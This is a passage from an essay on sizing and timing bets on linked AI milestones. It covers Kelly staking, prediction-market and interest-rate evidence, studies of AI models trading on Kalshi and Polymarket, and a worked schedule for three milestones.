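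Remmelt's first offer was open to any reader. He said he revised his estimate that month partly because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving, and that Abramovitch had thought the bet through carefully. He might have reached the lower estimate before committing if he had asked Abramovitch to explain his 4%. Asking for the other side's reasons takes little effort, though people who expect to profit may not want to give them.

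The forecaster can also learn from how many people accept. Suppose five people with independent information see the offer, and each accepts at the rates above. B's probability falls to about 13% if four accept and rises to about 85% if only two do. The forecaster should read all the replies before committing to any bet, because otherwise they will hold the most contracts when B is least likely.

An offer should also have an expiry date. If the forecaster leaves the $0.40 offer open until A resolves, other people can wait for the result and accept only if A fails. The forecaster would then pay $0.40 for a contract worth $0.15, a loss of $0.25. With a 40% chance that A fails, the average loss from leaving the offer open is $0.10 per contract.

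### Substitutes for a price

When no one is quoting a price for the milestone itself, the forecaster can look for a similar estimate elsewhere.

The easiest substitute for a market price to find is often the median on a forecasting site. It can show that a proposed price is far from what other people believe. In Marcus and Brundage's bet, for example, the Metaculus forecast of 17% was far below the 91% that Brundage needed to break even. But nobody on the site has promised to trade at the median, and it doesn't show how much individual forecasters disagree. The site's criteria may also differ from the bettor's. Remmelt noticed that his price for a crash was far from the Metaculus consensus, but also that Metaculus defined an AI "bust or winter" much more strictly than he would have.

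Traders in a play-money market have less reason to correct small errors than people trading for real money. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* gave these probabilities:

| Deadline | Probability | Increase since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | 10% | 6 points |
| End of December 2026 | 20% | 10 points |
| End of March 2027 | 22% | 2 points |
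| End of June 2027 | 27% | 5 points |

The figures imply that the bubble is five times as likely to burst in the last quarter of 2026 as in the quarter after it. There is no obvious reason for such a difference. It's more likely that too few people were trading to keep the prices for different deadlines consistent. For a forecaster with a deadline in March 2027, the 20% and the 22% are both rough guides.

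The definition matters even more. On Manifold, the bubble counts as popped if a fund holding seven large technology companies loses at least 35% within ten trading days. Traders gave this a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Under Remmelt and Abramovitch's criteria, a "crash" by that date had already become impossible months earlier.

Related contracts on real-money exchanges give traders stronger incentives, but even contracts with nearly identical payouts can have different prices. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) compared Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would finish above a certain level with Binance options. An option's price can be converted into the value of a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin finishes above the same level on the same date. Across three contracts in 2023, the Polymarket price was on average 6.3 percentage points higher than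 this value. The gap typically took about four hours to halve. It was larger when the event was unlikely and when expiry was further away.

Delayed payment can push up the price of an unlikely outcome, but these contracts were too short for that to explain much of a six-point gap. Portnaya thinks speculative demand for long shots is the more likely cause. Three contracts are a small sample, and using options from a different exchange increased the gap to 11 points. A similar test with Ethereum gave mixed results. Still, a six-point difference would remove more than half of the forecaster's edge on B. Option prices are also an imperfect measure of probability, because they reflect both how likely investors think bad outcomes are and what they will pay for protection against them.

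A related contract may be more useful for measuring the effect of news than for estimating a probability. Anthropic has no public share price, so when the US government designated it a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, Astral Codex Ten looked at two markets. A contract tracking the company's expected value at its stock market launch fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Polymarket's probability that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then regained half of that loss, rising to 83%. These recoveries suggest that traders at first overestimated the damage, but neither market shows whether the designation would delay Anthropic's models in reaching a milestone.

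Share prices in general have the same problem. Shares in an AI company can fall because investors expect less progress, or because they expect a rival to earn the profits. According to Pringle's headline, shares fell in February because investors had assumed that almost every technology company would be a winner. A forecaster who treated the fall as evidence against B may have mistaken a change in who would profit for a change in the pace of AI.

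Interest rates avoid the question of which company wins. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would have to offer them more. In a standard economic model, the rate is approximately

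*r* = *δ* + *θg*,

where *δ* measures impatience, including the yearly risk of death, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less useful. If *δ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 11%. Long-term rates were nowhere near that level, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets didn't expect such a transformation in the next few decades.

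In a newer test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied changes in US bond yields, rather than their levels, around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields fell on average. If each release had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen.

Interest rates are informative only about changes large enough to affect the whole economy, so a milestone such as B could occur on time without moving them. They also respond to government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks, and the investors who set them may not have thought much about AI. They are better evidence about the kind of growth that Moll and MacAskill bet on than about a benchmark score.

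### From accuracy to profit

A forecaster who does find a price still needs to know whether their disagreement with it will earn money. Gu and colleagues divide the expected profit from a bet into three parts. For a yes/no milestone and the Brier score, suppose the true probability is *t* and the forecaster buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts. The expected profit is

[(*t* − *q*)² − (*t* − *p*)²] + (*p* − *q*)² − *L*.

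The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy, which is positive if *p* is closer to the truth than the price is. The next term depends only on the size of the disagreement. *L* is the liquidity loss, the extra amount the forecaster pays because their own purchases push up the price.

Suppose A has a forecast of 60%, a price of $0.50 and a true probability of 52%. The market is more accurate than the forecaster, so the first part is −0.006. The disagreement adds 0.010. If the forecaster can buy everything at $0.50, the profit is 0.004. They profit despite having the worse forecast because their forecast and the true probability are both above the price.

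In a thin market, the same forecast can lose money. Suppose the price rises steadily from $0.50 to $0.60 as the forecaster buys. They pay an average of $0.55 for contracts worth $0.52, *L* is 0.010, and they lose 0.006. When a purchase moves the price all the way to the forecaster's own probability in this way, the last two parts cancel and only an advantage in accuracy brings a profit. A forecaster facing a thin quote should therefore calculate the average price of the whole stake before buying.

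The gap between buying and selling prices also creates a range where no bet is worthwhile. If a yes contract costs $0.48 and a no contract costs $0.56, the forecaster should buy yes if their probability is above 48%, buy no if it is below 44%, and do nothing in between.

Gu and colleagues extend this analysis to prices that change over time. The edge of someone who buys and holds until resolution depends on the true probability, which nobody can observe, while the edge of someone who adjusts their position after every price change depends on the next price. If the forecaster buys B at $0.35 and sells next month at $0.40, they make $0.05 whether or not B eventually occurs. They can check this second edge every month by comparing their forecasts with the prices that followed. But a good record at predicting next month's price doesn't prove that they are right about B, and the price may fall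 first even if they are right.

Gu and colleagues tested their staking rules on 94,453 forecasts that 18 versions of AI models had made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They assumed that the trades wouldn't move prices. When they staked in proportion to the edge, six of the 18 made a statistically clear profit, with returns of 17% to 39% on the money spent. Five of the six were more accurate than the market. The sixth, a version of GPT-5.5, was less accurate but profited from the size of its disagreements with the market.

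The rule beat the Kelly stake by more than 90 percentage points for almost every model, but this comparison may understate how well Kelly staking performs. Gu and colleagues' printed formula divides the edge by 1 − *q* for every bet, which is correct for yes contracts, but for no contracts it should divide by *q*. If the forecast is 50% and the price is $0.90, the printed formula gives a stake of 400% of the bankroll, when the Kelly stake is 44%. They also allowed borrowing whenever a stake exceeded 100%, which a correct Kelly stake on a single contract never does. If they applied the formula as printed, some of the huge losses came from the error in the formula rather than from the Kelly rule.

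They also ran a live test on Kalshi with Google's Gemini 3 and $200 of real money. Over 26 days in April and May 2026, the system placed 396 orders, 236 of which went through, and ended with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Gu and colleagues also describe live trading in late March that made $45.65 on the size of the US oil reserve. The government had announced a large release of oil, but Gemini 3 correctly predicted that the official measurement would come too early to show it. The system bought yes contracts at $0.12 and sold them the next day at $0.87.

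The test shows the method can survive fees and unfilled orders over a month, but it is far too small to establish a reliable return. It also covered only markets due to close within 2 to 14 days, partly to avoid tying up money, whereas a contract on C would have been open for three years. Gu and colleagues excluded a market on the month's top AI model because its rules didn't name the ranking that would decide the winner.

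### Acting on a range of later prices

A forecaster who can't predict B's exact price after A's result can still give a range. Suppose they expect it to be between $0.42 and $0.58 if A succeeds. If traders are consistent and give A a 50% chance, the price after A fails will be between $0.12 and $0.28, because the two prices must average today's $0.35.

| | Slow market | Fast market |
|---|---|---|
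| Price of B if A occurs | $0.42 | $0.58 |
| Price of B if A fails | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| Expected profit from waiting | $0.19 | $0.054 |
| Expected profit from buying now and holding | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Advantage of waiting | $0.09 | −$0.046 |

If either waiting or buying now had been better at both ends of the range, the forecaster could have chosen it without knowing the exact price. Here, the better choice depends on how quickly the market responds.

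When the two ends disagree, the forecaster can divide the stake. Let *G* be the most they could gain by waiting and *L*ᵥ the most they could lose. They should buy this share of the stake now:

*L*ᵥ / (*G* + *L*ᵥ) = 0.046 / (0.09 + 0.046), or about one third.

They keep the other two thirds for after A's result. In either kind of market, they then do at most about $0.03 per contract worse than the best choice in hindsight. They could do $0.046 worse by waiting with the whole stake, or $0.09 worse by buying everything now.

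This rule is for someone who doesn't know which end of the range is more likely. If the forecaster thinks both ends are equally likely, waiting with the whole stake has the higher average profit, and dividing the stake gives up about $0.007 per contract for a milder worst case. The rule also assumes that a bet is final and that someone will still be selling after A resolves. If the offer might disappear, the forecaster should lower the expected profit from waiting before comparing the two ends. If they can resell cheaply on an exchange, they have much less reason to hold back any of the stake.

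## A worked schedule for three milestones

The forecaster starts with $10,000 and no open bets. They can commit to several milestones today, or bet on A and decide about the others once A resolves. This section compares the two plans by expected growth in log wealth, which a Kelly bettor tries to maximise. To such a bettor, growth of 0.028 is worth as much as a certain gain of about $280. Until the tests further down, the forecaster holds every bet to resolution and cash earns no interest.

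### Betting on A and B today

A and B have four joint outcomes. Both occur with probability 39%, only A with 21%, only B with 6% and neither with 34%. If the forecaster stakes a share *a* of the bankroll on A and *b* on B, expected growth is

0.39 ln(1 + *a* + 1.857*b*) + 0.21 ln(1 + *a* − *b*) + 0.06 ln(1 − *a* + 1.857*b*) + 0.34 ln(1 − *a* − *b*),

where 1.857 is the profit per dollar on a winning B contract bought at $0.35. No simple formula gives the best pair of stakes. According to Tepelyan and Lam, one generally exists only when there is exactly one more outcome than there are bets. A spreadsheet solver finds the maximum at about 12.7% on A and 10.7% on B, with a growth of 0.028.

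If each bet were sized on its own, the stakes would be 20% on A and 15.4% on B. Placing both stakes gives a growth of 0.020, the same as betting on A alone, because B usually fails when A does.

### Betting on A first

For a single contract, the Kelly stake turns each dollar of bankroll into *p*/*q* if the milestone occurs and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The growth is therefore

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

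This quantity is called the relative entropy between the forecaster's probability and the price. The same formula gives the growth from a "no" contract when *p* is below *q*.

A forecaster who plans to bet on B later should still stake 20% on A today. Growth from the bet on B will be a percentage of whatever money remains, so it doesn't affect the best stake on A. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) shows that a long series of bets splits into separate problems, one for each date, if each bet settles before the next begins.

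B's contribution depends on its price after A resolves.

| Price of B after A occurs / fails | Growth from A | Growth from B | Total | Equivalent certain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: $0.35 / $0.35 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.172 | $1,876 |
| In step with the forecaster's belief: $0.55 / $0.05 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.061 | $625 |
| Caught up with it: $0.65 / $0.15 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 | $203 |
| *Both bets today* | | | *0.028* | *$280* |

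If B's price doesn't change, knowing A's result raises the growth from betting on B alone from 0.021 to 0.152. The difference of 0.131 is the mutual information between A and B, a measure of how much one result reveals about the other. Permuter and colleagues credit this finding to Kelly's 1956 paper. The gain would be the same at any other price for B, as long as A's result didn't change that price. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) gives a similar finding for investors who can trade continuously.

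### Why waiting wins when the price moves in step

In the middle row, each contract has an expected profit of $0.10 whether the forecaster buys now or later. Waiting still raises growth by 0.033, for two reasons.

About 0.014 comes from reusing the money. The forecaster gets back what is left from A before betting on B, so they can bet more after a win and less after a loss. If both bets are open at once, a single disappointment can cause losses on both. This matters mainly because A and B are linked. If they were unrelated, having both bets open at once would lower the result by less than 0.001.

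The other 0.019 comes from B's new prices. A ten-point edge is worth about as much at $0.55 as at $0.35, but far more at $0.05. At $0.35, the Kelly stake buys about 0.44 contracts for each dollar of bankroll. At $0.05 it buys 2.1, so the same $0.10 edge per contract produces nearly five times the expected profit.

A forecaster who has lost the bet on A and has $8,000 left would spend about $840 on nearly 17,000 contracts. Few markets on AI milestones would have that many for sale at the quoted price. If the forecaster couldn't buy any, growth would fall from 0.061 to about 0.033, which is still above the 0.028 from committing to both bets today.

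### The break-even

Suppose B's price will either stay in step or catch up, and let *x* be the probability that it stays in step. Waiting is better if

0.0201 + 0.0405*x* > 0.0276,

which requires *x* to be above about 19%. If the alternative to catching up is an unchanged price, the forecaster needs that to happen with a probability of only 5%. When they counted the profit on a single contract, the same comparison required 38%. A Kelly bettor gains more from waiting because they can bet heavily on a large edge. They would put 46% of the bankroll on yes after A occurs, or 57% on no after it fails. Few people should trust their own probabilities enough to do that.

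The in-step prices are also somewhat favorable to the forecaster, because they average less than today's $0.35. At $0.60 and $0.10, which are consistent with today's price, waiting and committing now are practically tied, with growth of 0.0282 and 0.0276 respectively.

The speed of the market could break the tie. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) compared Kalshi prices during 1,438 basketball games with win probabilities calculated from the state of play. When the calculated probability changed, the price moved about 64% as far within the same minute, and much of the rest followed over the next several minutes. After eye-catching events such as lead changes, prices lagged more when few people were trading.

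If B's price moved 64% of the way to $0.60 or $0.10, it would pause at $0.51 or $0.19, and a forecaster who bought then would get total growth of 0.046. But Angelini and De Angelis found that the gap between buying and selling prices removed any simple profit from the delay. Traders could have longer to act on an AI result that takes days to interpret than on a three-point shot. Prices can also overshoot, so a forecaster who waits might get a better price than today's. Astral Codex Ten observed this when the market on Anthropic's valuation dropped and then partly recovered.

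### Adding C

The forecaster's probability for C becomes about 41% if A occurs and 14% if it doesn't. If the forecaster commits to all three bets today, the best stakes are 12.6% of the bankroll on A, 6.2% on B and 5.6% on C. These stakes give a growth of 0.031, only about 0.003 more than the plan with just A and B. Staking the Kelly amount calculated separately for each bet, 45.6% of the bankroll in total, would give a growth of only 0.004.

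The alternative is to bet on A today and consider B and C together once A resolves. Suppose both prices stay in step, with C always eight cents below the forecaster's probability. The schedule is then:

| Date | Bankroll | Stake on A | Stake on B | Stake on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10,000 | $2,000 at $0.50 | – | – |
| After A occurs | $12,000 | – | $2,040 at $0.55 | $720 at $0.33 |
| After A fails | $8,000 | – | $700 at $0.05 | $320 at $0.06 |

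This schedule has a growth of 0.065. If both prices catch up with the forecaster, it earns only the 0.020 from A. Waiting is therefore better than committing to all three today if the in-step case is more than about 24% likely.

If the prices will stay in step, the forecaster shouldn't buy any C today. They will already be betting on B in the second year, and C pays mostly when B occurs, so even a small early stake on C lowers growth slightly. If the prices will catch up, C is worth buying now. Stakes of 15.7% on A and 7.8% on C raise growth from 0.020 to 0.029, but the forecaster has to wait three years for the extra 0.009.

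C has the lowest expected return of the three, at 10.9% a year, and money staked on it early can't be used for a better bet in the meantime. Unless the forecaster is fairly confident that C's price will catch up, they should wait until A resolves before betting on C. They can then use the backward induction described earlier to decide whether to buy C or wait for B to resolve. The in-step assumption can't extend to that last decision, because C's probability drops to 5.5% if B fails, and a price eight cents lower would be negative.

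### Changing one assumption at a time

| Growth | Both bets today | Wait, unchanged price | Wait, in-step price | Wait, caught-up price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.028 | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| Cash earns 5% (growth above that of cash) | 0.013 | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Probabilities five points too high | −0.008 | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Offer on B expires before A resolves | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

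**Interest at 5%.** If cash earns an illustrative 5% a year and open contracts earn nothing, the best stakes today fall to 11.8% on A and 6.0% on B. Money for B earns an extra year of interest if the forecaster waits, so the break-even falls from 19% to about 6%. C is affected most. It still passes the hurdle for money tied up for three years, but its stand-alone Kelly stake falls from 10.3% to 6.1%, and its growth from 0.017 to 0.005. An exchange that pays interest on open positions would reverse much of this effect, and Gebele and Matthes argue that such support is more valuable in markets where the money stays fully locked up.

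Suppose the forecaster can sell B without cost when A resolves. B's price will then be $0.60 or $0.10, depending only on A, so a contract bought today at $0.35 gains or loses $0.25 in the first year. Until A resolves, B is therefore a second bet on A. Someone who spends $1,073 on B gets about 3,066 contracts and stands to gain or lose $766, so they should cut their stake on A by that amount, from $2,000 to $1,234. They then do exactly as well as someone who waits.

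With resale, the forecaster should buy B early only if it is a cheaper way to bet on A than A itself. B would be cheaper if its price were sure to catch up. One B contract and half a "no" contract on A would then cost $0.60 together and be worth $0.65 whether or not A happened. A guaranteed profit like this is a good reason to doubt that anyone can be sure of B's later prices.

Suppose the forecaster's probabilities are five points too high, so that A's true chance is 55%, and B's is 60% if A occurs and 10% if it fails. The forecaster doesn't know this and keeps the original stakes. Committing to both bets now loses money in the long run, while waiting at the in-step price still earns a little.

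Permuter and colleagues cite a limit on the growth lost by using the wrong probabilities. The limit is the relative entropy between the true and believed probabilities. For a single contract, the loss equals that limit and doesn't depend on the price. On A, the error reduces growth by 0.005, which is all the growth that a true chance of 55% offers. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, uses the same quantity to study misjudged probabilities and stakes.

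Halving every stake raises the growth from committing today from −0.008 to 0.003, and the in-step figure from 0.004 to 0.017. If the original probabilities were right, halving would reduce the two figures by 0.007 and 0.013, respectively. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) also found that returns were highest with a method that allowed for errors and bet much less than the standard Kelly rule.

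A small average error doesn't guarantee a profit. Gu and colleagues tested seven models whose probabilities differed from observed frequencies by only 2.4 points on average. Those models lost 8.6% of the money they staked, while three models with an average error of 8.2 points lost 7.2%. Profit depends more on whether the forecaster is right when they disagree with the price.

If the only offer on B disappears before A resolves, waiting means never betting on B. The forecaster should take the offer today and reduce the stake on A to make room. If they have already put 20% on A and can't withdraw it, the best stake on B is 7.7%, which gives a growth of about 0.026. They should also ask why someone is offering B on these terms.

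### Which results carry over to other bets

The stakes, the break-evens of 19% and 24%, the near tie at consistent prices, and the advice to leave C for later apply only to this example. They depend on invented probabilities and on the assumption that A affects C only through B. If a common factor, such as the general pace of AI progress, drives all three milestones, A's result will still be evidence about C after B resolves.

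Some conclusions hold beyond this schedule for a forecaster who maximises log wealth. The forecaster should stake less on "yes" bets about milestones that tend to succeed or fail together than if sizing each bet alone. Free information can't reduce expected growth if the price and the offer stay the same. A later bet doesn't change the best stake on an earlier one if the earlier one settles first and its result doesn't depend on the forecaster's wealth.

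A forecaster with a target and a deadline needs a different rule. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) studies a simulated bettor who must multiply their money by a fixed amount in a limited number of rounds. Staying close to the Kelly stake works well when the bettor is on schedule, but betting more can be better when they are behind, and betting less when they are ahead. For example, someone who needs $20,000 at the end of year 1, and can bet only on A, has a 60% chance of getting it if they stake everything and no chance if they stake 20%.

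### A procedure and its inputs

The AI agent in *Beyond Forecasting* follows a similar sequence automatically. It ranks contracts, stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, limits the total staked on contracts tied to the same event, reviews its positions, and stops opening new ones after a large enough loss. Fixed code enforces the limits, so the language model can't override them.

The agent's developers replayed 58 archived forecasts under different staking rules. Betting $10 on each lost 10.7% of the money staked, and betting in proportion to the edge lost 55.5%. The full procedure made 42 of the bets and earned 15.9%. Betting $10 on each of those 42 would have lost 4.7%, so the gain depended on how the agent sized a few dozen bets. Some of the bets had not yet resolved, so the developers valued them at market prices. The forecasts scored worse than always answering 50%, with a Brier score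 of 0.329 on the resolved questions. This may explain why betting in proportion to the edge did badly here but worked well for the more accurate models that Gu and colleagues tested.

The quarter-Kelly stakes for A, B and C, calculated separately, are 5%, 3.8% and 2.6%. They give a growth of 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the best joint stakes, and require no solver.

A person can apply the methods in this order:

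1. For each milestone, estimate the probability of a yes ruling, and how it would change after each earlier result. Take any market price into account once.
2. Drop every contract whose expected return is below what the money could earn elsewhere over the same time. Rank the rest by yearly return.
3. For each later decision date, write down a low and a high price and the chance that the offer will still be open.
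4. Find the best joint stakes for committing today and their growth. Compare this with the growth from waiting at each of the later prices.
5. If waiting wins at some prices and loses at others, work out the break-even probability and decide which side of it is more plausible.
6. Reduce the chosen stakes to allow for errors, and set a limit on the total for milestones that could fail together.
7. Repeat the calculation when a milestone resolves, a price moves a lot or a new offer appears.

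The inputs are the bankroll, the deadlines, today's prices and the amounts available at them, trading costs, the interest rate on cash and on open positions, and the forecaster's typical error. For linked milestones, the forecaster also needs the probability of each combination of results. Later prices are usually the hardest input to estimate, and in this example they affect the growth from waiting more than any other assumption does.
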